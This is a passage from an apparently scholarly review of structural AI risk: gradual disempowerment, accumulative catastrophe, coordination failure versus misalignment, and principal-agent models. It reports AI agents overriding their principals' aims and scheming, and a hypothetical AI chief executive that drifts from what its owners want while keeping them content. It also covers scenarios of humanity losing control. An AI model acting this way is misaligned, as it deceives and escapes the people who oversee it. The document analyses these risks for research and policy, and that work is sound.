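Some supporters expect the severe outcomes. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Mowshowitz treats gradual disempowerment as the default outcome if AI reliably obeys its users and nothing more dramatic goes wrong first, and he doubts that people would survive it for long. Duvenaud puts the chance of losing much of what humanity values by 2100 at 70 to 80 percent, but he thinks a mixture is most likely, in which people are partly disempowered and then lose control of a misaligned system. The more society depends on AI by then, the harder it would be to shut such a system down.

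### Accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) described another slow route to catastrophe a year before *Gradual Disempowerment*. Most discussion of existential risk concerns "decisive" events, such as a superintelligence suddenly seizing control. In an "accumulative" catastrophe, smaller harms build up and weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to greenhouse gas emissions, which matter little individually but add up.

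The idea draws on systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another. A small disturbance, such as a fault in one AI model, spreads to other models that rely on its output, and feedback amplifies it. Near a critical threshold, even a minor disturbance can move the whole system into a different state.

Suppose a society can survive any shock smaller than 10, and AI-related harms reduce that limit by 5 percent a year. After ten years the limit is just under 6. A shock of size 6, which the society could easily have survived at the start, would now cause it to collapse. People would blame the shock, though most of the damage came earlier. If the society repaired itself as fast as the harms weakened it, the limit would stay at 10.

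Kasirzadeh's main scenario is set in 2040 and combines several harms that people already study. Personalized propaganda makes public debate nearly impossible. Criminals use household devices to attack power grids, and small laboratories use AI to design pathogens. Surveillance spreads in democracies as well as dictatorships. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. A society might survive any one of these harms, but each makes the others harder to handle.

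The scenario is meant to connect researchers concerned with existential risk and those concerned with AI ethics, who often argue. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, has contrasted his own worries about AI with Timnit Gebru's ethical concerns, which he did not regard as existentially serious. If harms accumulate, work on misinformation or discrimination could also reduce existential risk. Vredenburgh, in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, uses Kasirzadeh's distinction to argue that a model of how humanity might survive AI should cover more of the ways a catastrophe could happen.

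Kasirzadeh does not estimate where the thresholds lie, so the argument shows how a collapse could happen but not how likely one is. In Kasirzadeh's account, power grids, markets and governments fail, whereas in the gradual disempowerment described by Kulveit and colleagues, they may work very well but no longer serve human interests. The remedies can therefore conflict. For example, taking slow, error-prone people out of a power grid's control room might make a collapse less likely but disempowerment more likely.

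### Whether people would resist

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that both accounts include only positive feedback, in which each change encourages more of the same. Real societies also have negative feedback, because people notice what is happening and organize against it. The Luddites, English textile workers, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. Jedlička points out that many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organizing.

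Jedlička also expects countries to follow different paths, some of which may lead to backlash or open conflict. One reason is that the European Union has strong labor protections, while China's government keeps a firm grip on its companies. Another is that early choices can last, as when Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 settled a dispute between railways over track width.

Kulveit and colleagues expect automated police and surveillance to suppress revolt. Historical cases don't settle whether resistance would work. The Luddites and the rioters had little lasting effect on the use of machines. When Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI, they could put pressure on studios because the studios needed scripts. The same strike would achieve much less if machines could write scripts just as well. Resistance is therefore most likely to work early, while employers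 and governments still depend on people.

Jedlička thinks resistance may come early. He uses "social singularity" for the point when the expectation of extremely powerful AI changes society enough to redirect the technology before it arrives. Predicting disempowerment could then prevent it. The 2026 calls to slow development fit this idea, since they came before any mass unemployment, but none has yet produced a binding limit.

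He concedes that a failed uprising could strengthen the people it was directed against, and that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupted them. He also concedes that although societies have escaped many technological traps before, only those that escaped are still here to find that reassuring. If his argument is right, a slide into powerlessness is less likely to happen without conflict.

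### What people could do, and when

Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. They propose four kinds of work:

- *Measuring influence.* Statisticians could report AI's share of GDP separately from those of labor and capital. Others could track how many major corporate decisions AI makes, how much popular media people create, and how complicated laws become.
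- *Limiting AI's influence.* Laws could require human oversight of critical decisions and restrict AI systems from owning assets. Taxes on AI revenue could pay for human participation in important industries.
- *Strengthening people's influence.* Democratic processes could become faster and more representative, and AI delegates could argue for individuals in places where events move too quickly for them.
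- *Aligning whole systems.* Researchers could study what it would mean for a civilization of people and machines to serve the people in it.

The limits would be costly, which gives companies and countries a reason to evade them. If they cut a country's growth from 5 to 3 percent a year, then after 35 years its economy would be about half the size of a rival's that started at the same size and accepted no limits. The country whose people had more say over their government would then be the weaker one. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps, and think they would depend on international coordination.

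Davidson doubts that keeping people in charge is the right goal, because people are often selfish and incompetent and well-aligned AI might make better decisions on their behalf. He also thinks that researchers can wait, because a slow problem gives people time to understand it and AI could help to solve it. Duvenaud wants better forecasting, government and coordination before people lose their practical power. If people do lose influence gradually, waiting would help them understand the problem but leave them less able to act on it.

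Measurement is the least controversial of the proposals, but it has hardly begun. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, lists gradual loss of control as a catastrophic risk separate from sudden loss of control. AI companies typically test for dangerous abilities, which matter for the sudden kind, but these tests would not reveal that a government had stopped needing its citizens. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) finds that even for military AI alone, gradual disempowerment still needs a formal definition. It suggests that researchers might eventually detect disempowerment by following the same systems over many years.

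*Who's in Charge?* (2026) uses data on individual language model users to study something narrower, "situational disempowerment," in which using AI leaves someone with, for example, a distorted view of reality or value judgments that are not authentically their own. Following an AI system's advice does not count by itself. The link to gradual disempowerment is indirect. If teams of people and AI produced work that reflected distorted values, and still outcompeted people working alone, much of the economy could drift away from what people want. Conversation data could show the distortion but not whether such teams were outcompeting people working alone.

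Employment figures are also hard to interpret. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports no significant effect on overall employment, which is evidence that mass replacement has not already happened. This is only weak evidence about whether it will happen later, because Kulveit and colleagues also expect wages to do well at first. In the example with 100 hours of work per product, pay rises fivefold and workers keep their whole share of output until shortly before the collapse. An economist watching either number would get almost no warning, but the share of work that only people can do falls steadily from the start.

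## Whether structural risk reduces to misalignment or principal-agent failure

An early warning of gradual disempowerment would be useful only if people knew what to fix, and they disagree about that. Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that the convincing versions of the scenario either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding power. If every structural scenario requires a misaligned system, better alignment would prevent them all, and competition would not be a separate route to catastrophe.

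### The argument for reduction

An AI system's principal is the person or institution it acts for. The argument that structural disasters are misalignment in disguise has five steps:

1. People do not want to die out or lose control of their future.
2. An aligned AI system serves what its principal wants.
3. A capable system would foresee a coming disaster, and an aligned one would warn its principal.
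4. Aligned systems would then help their principals avoid the disaster.
5. If every AI system were capable and aligned, the disaster would therefore not happen, so a disaster caused by capable systems shows that at least one was misaligned.

Critch's "successionists," who would accept machines replacing humanity, are exceptions to the opening premise. The third step concerns ability as much as loyalty, since a loyal adviser can be wrong. The fourth step is the most doubtful because it infers what all the principals can achieve together from what each one wants. Two countries can destroy each other even if both have skilled and loyal generals.

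### The 2021 exchange

Critch published *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* on March 31, 2021. In the comments, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy objected that the automated companies in his production web were misaligned with their owners in the ordinary way. Critch asked her to identify a particular disloyal decision. Christiano instead asked which decisions an aligned automated chief executive would make as its company stopped benefiting people.

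Christiano accepted that an aligned company would automate, trade with other automated companies and produce as efficiently as it could. But he argued that its shareholders would still own the proceeds, and that an aligned chief executive would tell the board if things were going wrong, because catastrophe would harm the owners too. If oxygen ran short, the company would work as hard to secure it as to secure electricity. He added that human companies already compete under similar pressure, and that most of what they make ends up as things people want.

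Critch replied that Christiano was treating alignment as a yes-or-no property when it is a matter of degree. Small shortfalls add up over many decisions, as in his earlier example of an operation repeated a million times. If each decision matches the owners' wishes with probability 0.9999, the chance that a million independent decisions all do so is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. That is alarming only if mistakes are hard to repair, because the company would make 100 bad decisions on average and might survive if someone corrected them. Critch considered whether nearly aligned systems would correct themselves, but doubted that this would happen from a wide range of starting points.

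He also described how a loyal system could drift when boards check in less often to keep up with rivals, as they do in the production web. The automated chief executive warns its board that its decisions will match their wishes less well, and the directors tell it to go ahead. The boards fail to agree to keep supervising, partly because antitrust law limits what competitors may agree on. Critch attributes the failure to this lack of agreement among the boards.

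Christiano called this chief executive misaligned. To him, a system that keeps its owners content while moving further from what they really want was a central example of what alignment research should prevent. He agreed that an aligned system would not automatically succeed at bargaining. One commenter suggested that the two men had different kinds of check-in in mind. If a small team can correct the system in a couple of days, it starts out only slightly misaligned, but if a check takes much of the effort that went into training the system, it was never well aligned.

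The dispute is partly about what "aligned" means. Critch's boards want to keep up with their rivals and to stay in control, but competition stops them from doing both. Whether a system that serves the more urgent wish counts as aligned depends on the definition. In his reply to Davidson, Kulveit said that gradual disempowerment does not require misalignment if "aligned" means roughly doing what the developer wants and approves, but does if it means carrying out what humanity as a whole would want after careful reflection.

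### Two boards with perfectly faithful machines

A hypothetical example avoids the dispute over words by assuming perfect loyalty. Two companies each have an automated chief executive that always does what is best for its company's shareholders and never misleads them. Each board can either require that it approve major decisions or drop the requirement.

- The market is worth $20 million. Companies that work at the same speed earn $10 million each. If only one drops approval, it works faster and earns $16 million, leaving $4 million.
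- A company without approval expands faster than regulators can follow and damages a water supply that both groups of shareholders need. Each such company costs each group $5 million.

The payoffs, in millions of dollars with company A's first, are as follows.

| | B keeps approval | B drops approval |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps approval** | 10, 10 | −1, 11 |
| **A drops approval** | 11, −1 | 0, 0 |

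Company A's AI chief executive tells the board that dropping approval will earn A $1 million more whatever company B does. It also says, correctly, that if both companies do this, each will be $10 million worse off than if neither had. B's AI chief executive gives its board the same advice. Both boards understand the advice and drop approval. Neither AI has disobeyed or deceived anyone, and better forecasts would not help, because everyone already knows what will happen.

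Now suppose the companies sign a treaty that fines either of them $3 million for dropping approval, and inspectors catch every violation. If its rival keeps approval, a company earns $8 million by dropping it and $10 million by keeping it. If its rival drops approval, the company loses $3 million by dropping it and $1 million by keeping it. Both companies therefore keep approval and earn $10 million each. The treaty changes the outcome while the machines stay as loyal as before, so by the test Bostrom applied to Castle Bravissimo, the earlier outcome was a coordination failure.

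A $3 million fine deters cheating as long as inspectors catch more than a third of violations. Signing is worthwhile for each company if the treaty costs it less than $10 million.

In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) study games in which machines act for people. They separate failures of control, where a machine does not do what its principal wants, from failures of cooperation between machines. They prove that the principals' losses can be arbitrarily high in a game's only Nash equilibrium even if each machine shares its principal's preferences exactly and pursues them perfectly.

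In a milder example from their paper, two self-driving cars choose between a motorway and a beach road. A car alone on the motorway gets 6 and a car alone on the beach road gets 2, but if both take the motorway, congestion reduces each to 3. Both take it, for a total of 6, though splitting up would give them 8. The car sent to the beach road would lose 1 and the other would gain 3, so both passengers would be better off if the one on the motorway paid the other 2. Without a way to arrange such payments, cars loyal to their passengers both take the motorway.

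The reduction argument therefore fails logically. But both games leave out negotiation, and capable machines might be very good at it.

### Whether bargains would come cheaply and early enough

Kosoy argued that people with aligned AI could ask it to design systems that cooperate, and that an uncooperative system would have reason to change itself into a cooperative one if it saw even a small chance that others would do the same. The dispute is therefore about whether aligned AI would make bargaining easy enough, soon enough. In the game above, a treaty worth $10 million to each company is useless if it takes four years to negotiate and the water supply is ruined in three.

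Shulman gave the most concrete reason for optimism. In 2021 the United States, its NATO allies and Japan had a combined GDP of over $40 trillion and China had over $14 trillion, out of a world total of more than $130 trillion. These governments regulate companies, and have invaded small countries, for reasons much less serious than human extinction. Honest AI advisers would tell their leaders that unregulated competition was about to kill them along with everyone else. A bargain would be feasible because only a few powers would need to agree, and they could slow down a great deal while staying ahead of smaller rivals. He made an exception for the case where AI let tiny firms or countries match the superpowers before anyone could stop them.

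Shulman expected reasonably good alignment to remove most of the danger. He accepted that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks even with aligned advisers, but thought they probably wouldn't. Critch was less confident. He gave at least a 10 percent chance that, this century, two or more cultures would keep loosening their control over technology until people died out against their will. He gave a takeover by a single power at most about a 3 percent chance.

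Critch suggested that the change could be too gradual to alarm anyone. In his example, two cultures both want to preserve human values, but a faction in one of them puts efficiency ahead of those values. Its automated companies make that culture richer until it threatens the other. The threatened culture then lets a similar faction grow. The AI systems faithfully serve the people in each faction. Christiano asked why the faction would win when people with better values could invest just as much, drawing on Shulman's argument that keeping good values puts a competitor at little disadvantage.

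Critch thought the factions might cooperate more easily than their host cultures could, because producing more is a simpler goal to share than everything people value. Christiano answered that an American widget maker that gave its methods to Chinese competitors for free would lose money, so selection would work against it. This is a strong objection, since Critch's companies are supposed to succeed by competing. But a damaging practice can spread slowly without the companies cooperating, as the two-board game shows.

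Davidson generally expects leaders to coordinate, but he described a more practical obstacle when trying to build the best case against his own view. Suppose two countries each have an AI system and want proof that the other's will keep a promise. One system would have to inspect the other's training data and code for anything hidden. The other country refuses because the inspector might pass on secrets that help its owner, and nobody has verified the inspector either. The AI Futures Project imagines one solution, in which the American and Chinese systems jointly design a third system whose overriding purpose is to enforce their treaty, though both countries would still have to trust the design.

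Leaders would also have to want good advice and act on it. Steven Byrnes pointed out that Hugo Chávez imposed price controls in Venezuela even though he could have consulted the world's best economists, who would have told him the controls would be bad for the country. Byrnes doubts that AI which satisfies people's preferences will supply wisdom they lack, because people who dislike having their beliefs challenged may choose an AI system that doesn't challenge them. Developers could build systems that push people toward better judgment, but those systems would be steering their principals as well as serving them.

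Loyal systems can also be bad at bargaining. A commenter under Critch's post imagined governments that hand military decisions to AI because it has performed well at other tasks. The systems sincerely recommend automatic threats of retaliation, and a war follows too quickly for people to stop it. Shulman replied that systems powerful enough to be trusted with military decisions should also be able to forecast the risk. He may be right about highly capable AI, but governments could delegate these decisions to less capable systems, especially if they feared falling behind.

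His argument is strongest for extinction, because leaders who would die themselves have a strong reason to make a deal. It is weaker for a permanent loss of human influence, since those who gave it up might live in luxury. Kulveit and colleagues call that outcome relative disempowerment.

A single aligned system in charge of everything would have no rivals to bargain with, but *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues that it would still have to deal with people, institutions and other algorithms, and that nothing would be there to check it if its alignment were subtly wrong. *Institutional AI* (2026) argues that groups of aligned systems bring their own problems. Training each agent separately does not settle how to connect them. Dense connections let agents coordinate quickly but also spread errors quickly, while sparser connections contain errors but make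 them harder for the group to correct.

### Agents who know more than their employers

Economists have studied the principal-agent problem for decades: the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you, and knows more than you, to serve your interests. Hanson (2019), in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, used this research to argue against Christiano's account of gradual failure. An agent whose work is hard to observe can earn "agency rents," meaning more than it would need to be paid if the principal could see everything. Hanson expected these rents to grow roughly in line with the value of the work, so more capable AI would take more for itself but still leave people better off.

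An invented example shows where a rent comes from. A project is worth $100,000 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Careful work by a manager raises the chance of success from 40 to 80 percent but costs the manager $8,000 worth of effort. The owner cannot see the effort and can only pay a bonus for success. A bonus of $20,000 is just enough to make careful work worthwhile, because careful work then raises the manager's expected pay by $8,000. The manager expects $16,000 for $8,000 worth of effort, and the $8,000 difference is the rent. If many equally good managers wanted the job, the owner could charge the one hired up to $8,000 for it and recover the rent.

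Hanson's main point is that the principal-agent calculation already assumes a perfectly rational manager, so making the manager smarter would change nothing. Economic models usually assume agents who reason perfectly, and the rents in them are still modest. He asked readers to imagine a twelve-year-old monarch choosing advisers, and doubted that the child would be worse off with cleverer ones. The research does show that some conditions make agents harder to manage, for example when their actions are hidden or they can easily coordinate with one another.

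Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, replied after reviewing the research and consulting economists. When they asked Christiano whether his scenario needed enormous rents, he said ordinary rents would be enough to make AI systems collectively rich, and people would then face a powerful competitor. He compared this to China's rise, which makes Americans richer unless it leads to conflict. The worst losses would come later, from what AI systems did with their wealth, which agency models do not cover.

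Carlier and Davidson also found that principal-agent models leave out much of what worries people about AI. They found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Most models assume that courts enforce contracts and that the principal knows every action the agent could take. Suppose the manager in the example could fake a success for $1,000 and the owner had never thought of this. Faking would leave the owner with a worthless project and earn the manager $19,000, compared with $8,000 for careful work. Stuart Russell gives a deadly example, in which an AI system asked to make the oceans less acidic sets off a chemical reaction that uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere.

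The economist Daniel Garrett told Carlier and Davidson that such a model is easy to write, and that its conclusion follows so directly that economists may see little reason to study it. Hanson was unconvinced. He argued in the comments that ordinary employers are also unaware of things, so models that ignored this would already fail to explain real cases, and that one could call any theory sensitive to its assumptions. His argument supports a presumption that better agents usually help, but it has little bearing on cases where an agent can overpower its principal, which Carlier and Davidson thought were closer to the history of rulers killed by their own guards.

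Later work applies the principal-agent framework to AI. A 2023 paper by Phelps and Ranson, described in a comment under Hanson's post, found that agents built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overrode their principal's aims in a simple shopping task. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that hidden information and conflicting goals help explain why AI agents scheme, and that better training rewards alone will not stop the scheming. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) also treats alignment as a problem of delegation.

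Structural risk does not reduce to a principal-agent problem either. In the two-board game, each chief executive gets shareholders the best result available given what the other company does, so neither board loses anything to its agent. Carlier and Davidson describe a similar case in a footnote, where a country at war might sensibly hand power to a risky AI system even though this would make humanity as a whole worse off. They suggest that economists would study this as an externality, a cost to outsiders.

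### Whether misalignment reduces to coordination failure

One could also argue the reverse, that misalignment risk reduces to structural risk. No developer wants its own system to kill it. With enough time, developers would either learn to align powerful AI or decide not to build it, so if someone releases a misaligned system, competition must have rushed them. Shulman accepted part of this argument. He thought competitive pressure was the main reason anyone would give poorly aligned systems enough freedom to cause a catastrophe.

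In the 2025 debate over gradual disempowerment, Davidson argued that an intermediate level of misalignment would not last. Millions of fast AI researchers would have years to work on the problem, and they would solve it unless they were misaligned enough to sabotage the work. His argument depends on companies using the solution once they have it. One reply predicted that people might know how to align AI and still end up with misaligned systems, because the safe method would be slower or weaker and competitors would skip it.

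In the comments on the LessWrong version of *Gradual Disempowerment*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt uses a calculation to show how the two problems combine. In his example, Company A wants its AI systems to gain power and does not care whether people keep control of them. Company B wants people to stay in charge. B is equally likely to be anywhere from three months behind A to three months ahead, and the company that finishes first wins everything.

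If alignment is already solved, B's systems can compete as hard as A's while still deferring to people, so B wins almost half the time. If it is not solved, B might spend a month trying to solve it, with a 50 percent chance of success. B then wins the race only if it started more than a month ahead, which happens a third of the time. Its chance of winning with people in control is therefore one in six, and its risk of failure is five in six. Without A, the risk would still be one in two unless B worked on alignment for longer.

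More time would not save a united project that wrongly believed its system was safe, or one whose leaders knew the danger and accepted it. Reducing the risk to coordination failure therefore works only if "coordination" also includes knowing whether a system is safe and having the patience to wait to find out. Reducing it to misalignment requires a similarly broad definition, in which "alignment" includes skill at making deals with other people's systems.

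Rohin Shah concluded that the production web and Christiano's 2021 story both need the two failures, and that largely fixing either one would make the stories implausible. Critch agreed, but they differed over what a new researcher should work on. Shah guessed that alignment was the better choice for technical work, though he thought a researcher's interest in the subject mattered more. Critch expected companies to pay for alignment anyway, so he thought an additional researcher would do more good working on bargaining and governance. Christiano objected that in Critch's story, trillion-dollar companies try and fail to make their systems do what they want.

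## One tradition or several

The concepts from multipolar outcomes to gradual disempowerment resemble one another, but the reference lists of the earlier works are a better guide to whether they form one tradition, in which each writer built on the last. Kulveit and colleagues encourage that reading by surveying earlier work, including that of Bostrom, Dafoe, Hanson, Christiano, Critch and Hendrycks. However, a later survey can link writers who never read one another.

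### Who cites whom

Five of the main works have full reference lists and appeared late enough to cite most of the others. They are the research agenda *ARCHES* (Critch and Krueger, 2020), Hendrycks's 2023 paper on natural selection, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) and *Gradual Disempowerment*. The columns below list seven works they could have cited. A dash means that the work did not yet exist or is the citing work itself.

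| | Race model | *Super-intelligence* | Vulnerable world | Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Christiano 2019 | *ARCHES* | Hendrycks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critch and Krueger | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | – | – |
| Hendrycks | No | Yes | No | No | No | No | – |
| *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* | No | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Critch and Russell | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No |
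| Kulveit and colleagues | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Of 32 possible citations, the table has 11. *Superintelligence* received four of them, and no other work received more than two.

Even the four are weak evidence of a shared line of thought, because most of Bostrom's book is about controlling a single system. Critch and Russell list it among works on the dangers of superintelligent machines. Hendrycks mentions it to disagree with it, arguing that Bostrom's imagined AI, which turns everything into paperclips, would do badly among rivals without such an obsession. In an appendix he contrasts the older fear, that a "fanatical optimizer destroys us," with his own, that "evolutionary forces erode us." He presents his argument as a break with earlier work and does not cite Bostrom's 2004 paper on evolution, which makes a similar argument.

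The earlier works also drew little on one another. Armstrong and colleagues give seven references for the race model, none from economics or international relations. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's article has no reference list and mentions none of the other main works in its text. Critch and Russell retell the production web without citing the 2021 post in which Critch introduced it. Kulveit and colleagues cite a 2015 article by Dafoe but not his 2019 article on structural risk.

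Reference lists understate how much these writers knew of one another's ideas. Critch and Krueger note that much of the thinking about existential risk from AI was still informal in 2020. Critch thanks Bostrom, Armstrong, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Soares, among others, for conversations of at least three hours each, and Dafoe for comments on the draft. He did not cite Christiano's 2019 post, though the two had discussed the subject at length. In the vulnerable world paper, Bostrom thanks Armstrong, Shulman, Christiano and Dafoe, and Kulveit and colleagues thank Shulman. Owen Cotton-Barratt, an Oxford researcher, appears in all three sets of acknowledgments. Hendrycks thanks none of these people in either of his 2023 works, so his argument is probably the most independent.

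This work seems to come more from a circle of acquaintances working along two branches than from a series of papers building on one another. Hendrycks is mostly outside that circle. Later writers have begun to consider these works together. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), for example, describes both *TASRA* and gradual disempowerment in its discussion of related work.

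### A strategic branch and an economic branch

Writers in the strategic branch study races, arms control and the lack of an authority above governments. Much of their work came from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded and directed. The institute published the race model, and Bostrom wrote the vulnerable world paper there. Dafoe directed its Center for the Governance of AI, and Zwetsloot was an affiliate. The center became independent in 2021, and Oxford closed the institute in 2024.

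*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* approaches the same subject through political science. It cites Robert Jervis's 1978 article on the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others less safe, and John Mearsheimer's view that states seek power because nobody else will protect them. It applies Mearsheimer's point to AI, arguing that a system that wanted only to survive could have good reason to gather power if it feared attack and could not rely on others to retaliate.

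The economic branch concerns what happens to people when machines do their work and spread faster than humans do. It draws on Bostrom's early papers and Hanson's forecasts. Hendrycks adds evolutionary biology and the work of the economist Thomas Schelling, who showed that neighborhoods can become highly segregated even if everyone living there wants some diversity. This branch was never based at a single institution. Critch worked at Berkeley and Hendrycks at the Center for AI Safety, and *Gradual Disempowerment* came from six people at institutions from Prague to Toronto.

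Critch and Krueger are the clearest link between the branches. Their agenda lists "unsafe development races" and "economic displacement of humans" next to each other as hazardous social conditions. It cites Hanson's *The Age of Em* as well as the race model and the vulnerable world paper. Krueger later co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. Critch had started on the technical side, and in 2016 he wrote an alignment agenda at MIRI with Yudkowsky and two others.

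Dafoe's "On Technological Determinism" (2015) supplied an argument that joins the branches. It asks how far technology shapes society regardless of what people want. Scholars mostly used the term "technological determinism" to dismiss a claim, since close studies show people constantly adapting and rejecting inventions. Dafoe answered that determinism and its critics can both be right at different scales. A community can refuse a useful weapon or machine for a while, but over longer periods military and economic competition puts it at a disadvantage. Japan hardly improved its firearms during two centuries under the Tokugawa shoguns, then rushed to modernize its forces after American warships arrived in 1853.

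MacInnes, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2024), in "Anarchy as Architect," apply this reasoning to how states treat their people. They argue that an invention that seems beneficial can make people worse off by helping unequal states compete. For example, a new crop might double the harvest but be easy for officials to store and tax. A kingdom that seizes most of the grain can feed a bigger army than one that leaves it with the farmers. After enough wars, most farmers live under kingdoms that seize it. Kulveit and colleagues quote the paper's line that "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people."

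With AI in place of the crop, this is close to what Kulveit and colleagues fear from the state. The mechanism combines military rivalry, from the strategic branch, with selection, from the economic branch. Dafoe worked it out early, but of the five reference lists, only Kulveit and colleagues' includes his 2015 article. Most of the others reached similar conclusions without citing him.

Many readers outside universities met the idea in "Meditations on Moloch," which the psychiatrist Scott Alexander posted on his blog, Slate Star Codex, in July 2014. Alexander took the name Moloch, a god who demands child sacrifice, from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*. He used it for competitions in which people who sacrifice something they value to gain an edge displace those who won't. In one example, every citizen of a country must take painful electric shocks for eight hours a day and help kill anyone who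 refuses. Everyone hates the rule, but nobody can safely be the first to break it, so obedience is a Nash equilibrium. Alexander hoped that a superintelligence with human values would end such competitions, so his solution to coordination failure depends on solving alignment first. None of the five works cites the essay, though Kulveit and colleagues cite a later one by Alexander about automated companies.

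### Different premises and different cures

The branches agree that competition can lead to a result nobody wants, but they make different assumptions about how.

| | Race model | Hendrycks | Kulveit and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a developer buy safety by slowing down? | Yes, completely | In part, because every safeguard has flaws | It can keep people in charge, but loses ground to rivals |
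| Is there one winner? | Yes, the first team to finish | No, many AI systems spread | No |
| Is the harm sudden? | Yes | Mostly gradual | Gradual |
| Would a single government cure it? | Yes | It would weaken selection | Only in part |

Each answer in the last row follows from the writer's argument, although none of these writers puts the question quite this way. In the race model, merging every team into one project removes the reason to cut safety. Hendrycks tells an optimistic story in which a single trustworthy laboratory discovers how to build human-level AI and sells it so cheaply that nobody else bothers to compete. He considers the story highly improbable, but it shows that a monopoly could be safe in his argument too.

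Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to doubt that a world government would solve the problem. It would have no foreign rivals forcing it to automate, and it could restrain companies, but it could also automate until it no longer needed its citizens. It could therefore remove the danger that concerns the strategic branch and complete the process that people on the economic branch fear. Anyone who takes both dangers seriously needs institutions that are strong enough to bind rivals but still depend on the people they govern.

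The branches also differ over how long an agreement must last. In the race model, an agreement matters until the first AI is finished, after which it is too late or unnecessary. An agreement to keep people economically and politically important would have to last as long as machines could replace them.

### How technical pessimists use coordination failure

Technical pessimists have their own account of why people fail to cooperate. Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) is about when to expect a society to have missed something important. One chapter is called "Moloch's Toolbox," after Alexander's essay. Yudkowsky gives three reasons why bad practices last. The people in charge may gain nothing by changing them, they may be unable to tell which experts to believe, or the system may be stuck in so many places that nobody can fix it alone. In one example, American hospitals kept giving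 infants with damaged intestines an intravenous formula based on soybean oil, which could ruin their livers, despite evidence that fish oil was safer.

That year he made a related argument about AI in the essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence." He described an experiment in which smoke seeped into a room. People sitting alone usually reported it, but people sitting with others who ignored it usually didn't. A fire alarm warns everyone of a possible fire and makes leaving socially acceptable. Yudkowsky predicted that no event would do the same for AI, so people who were privately worried would keep waiting for one another to act.

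In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI companies to people climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings five times as much money as the one below, but the top rung blows up and kills everyone, and nobody knows which rung that is. They want an international treaty to stop the climb. As a guess at a safe limit, they suggest that nobody should own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring.

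This is a coordination failure, and structural pessimists could describe it in the same words. The two sides disagree about what happens once someone builds superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares think competition helps explain why people build it, but that everyone dies because of the machine's goals. They don't think having several superintelligences would help. In a 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster, Yudkowsky argued that 20 superintelligences with different goals would naturally cooperate with one another and leave humanity out. Critch also worries about machines that cooperate without people, but he hopes that better rules and bargaining could keep people included.

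The two views also imply different bargaining problems, as an example with invented numbers shows. Two states each value the present world at 0, winning a race to superintelligence at 10, losing it at −10 and extinction at −100. Only the first superintelligence matters, and if both states race, each is equally likely to build it.

- If the AI has a 5 percent chance of killing everyone, racing against a state that holds back is worth 4.5, so each state is tempted. If both race, each can expect −5. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the states need a treaty with penalties.
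- If the chance is 95 percent, racing against a state that holds back is worth −94.5, so neither wants to race alone. A state whose rival is already racing still does slightly better by joining in, but gains only 0.5. This is a stag hunt, and the states mainly need to convince each other that both understand the danger.

Yudkowsky and Soares think the real situation is like the 95 percent case, so they strongly emphasize persuading the public and political leaders. If the 5 percent figure is right, persuasion would help less, because two well-informed states would still race. The technical pessimists' problem would be easier to solve if everyone agreed with them, but it is hard to get agreement before anything has gone badly wrong.

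Their treaty would also cover less of what structural pessimists fear. A limit on chips could prevent the next, more dangerous generation of systems, but companies could keep replacing people with the systems they already had.
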